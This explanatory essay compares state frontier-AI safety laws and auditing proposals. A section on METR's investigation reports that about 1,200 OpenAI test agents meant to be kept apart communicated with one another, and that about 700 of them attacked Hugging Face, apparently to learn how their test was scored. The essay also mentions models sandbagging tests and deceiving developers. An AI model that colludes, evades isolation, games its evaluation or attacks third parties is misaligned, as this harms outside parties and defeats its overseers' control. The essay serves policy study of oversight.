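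All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would take 10,000 chips about 116 days if each performed a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second. The main duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois would not require a laboratory that trained an extremely capable model but had almost no revenue to hire an auditor, although Brundage and colleagues would want it audited.

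| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

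In the framework, the developer describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or attacks by an unsupervised model, or loss of control. This definition does not cover emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the 2026 proposal includes.

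In each state, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. In California and New York, a developer that used no outside evaluators could report that.

### What an Illinois auditor can do

The developer chooses the auditor, who must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not require a cooling-off period or limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

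The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require her to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. In her signed report, she must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose her methods and any conflicts of interest.

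Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but generally must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The act does not entitle them to the full report, even though they may be the only ones able to act on it.

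A bad finding has more serious consequences in Illinois than under New York City's hiring law. The developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, but failing to follow its own published framework is a violation, and the report could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about as much, so bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

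The act also has some of the weaknesses of the DNA software standard. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues report that frontier AI has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a developer could relax a limit it found inconvenient, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

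MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise it needs. A federal law could replace the state's rules, but Illinois would accept compliance with that law only if its audit requirements were at least roughly as strict.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what had happened. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described their findings and working conditions in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

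Their main finding was that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how their test was scored. The incident began in an internal experiment and involved an unreleased model, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed it. This supports the argument for examining the whole company.

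The investigators had unusually good access to the evidence. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and answers from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. On the third visit, they learned that they had misunderstood a recurring term in the messages, a mistake that would have stayed in the report if they had made only a single short visit.

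They still could not see everything. The data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and there was so much of it that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set limits on the investigation:

- It chose the period to investigate, from June 26 to July 13.
- The scope excluded earlier incidents, OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat.
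- It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had over 100.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. The investigators admit that they made some judgement calls partly out of concern that too uncomfortable a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an auditor can depend on a company without being paid by it.

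OpenAI did not have to respond to the findings. It published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation, but Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. They answered seven agreed questions rather than comparing OpenAI's conduct with a standard, so their work was closer to an accident investigation than a compliance audit.

METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months. One critic, commenting on a copy of the August report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted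 the kind of access that the US agency that investigates transport accidents has, by law if necessary.

The state laws would not provide this. An Illinois auditor could check whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures for incidents and for models used internally, but she would not have to find the cause. Developers may not have to report some incidents. If an attack on another company's computers injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

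### Protecting researchers who were not invited

Uninvited researchers can test only the public product, and developers' terms of service may forbid the tests they need. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions can look just like a criminal, and may lose her account or be sued. Contracted auditors also take legal risks. A small firm could face a lawsuit that would bankrupt it if its honest report caused the developer's share price to fall, so it might refuse to examine the riskiest systems.

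Brundage and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbour" that would protect people from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse what they find. A court could still decide afterwards that someone had broken these conditions. The protection should not be so broad that neither developer nor auditor is liable when an audited system does harm.

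Developers could offer much of this protection now by publishing rules for permitted tests and promising not to retaliate. But a company can withdraw its promise when a finding embarrasses it, which is a good reason to put the protection into law.

The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect a developer's employees, so they do not fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel almost identical to the one in Illinois, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's law. New York's act has no whistleblower rules.

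### Audits, licences or better tests first?

Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission to train or release a powerful model, much as a drug company needs approval for a new medicine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended a licensing agency and independent audits to the US Senate in May 2023. New York and Illinois will soon require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they operate there. This only creates a register of developers, and no official has to judge whether a model is safe.

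People who want audits to lead to a licence argue that a report published after release comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Illinois's yearly audits do not have to coincide with releases.

Others would rather have governments set an acceptable level of risk and let private bodies decide how companies should meet it and check that they do. Brundage and colleagues favour mainly private auditing under public oversight. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want a single institution to have too much power over AI. They don't propose audits as a replacement for regulation. They suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, and warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit.

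A more sceptical view is that nobody can yet measure danger well enough for either system. Test questions leak into training data, a test may not measure what its name suggests, and a model may deliberately underperform. Errors would matter a great deal for licensing. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones:

Dangerous models that fail the test = 5 × 0.80 = 4

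Safe models that fail the test = 95 × 0.10 = 9.5

A regulator relying on this test would refuse more than twice as many safe models as dangerous ones, and would still license one dangerous model.

This is a strong objection to basing licences on today's tests alone, but it doesn't justify postponing audits. An auditor can find out whether a company followed its release procedure, who can copy the weights, or whether managers ignored a warning without a better science of measurement. She could also check before each major release that the developer had completed the tests it promised, which would solve part of the timing problem. Deciding whether a model that passed those tests is safe enough to release will remain much harder.
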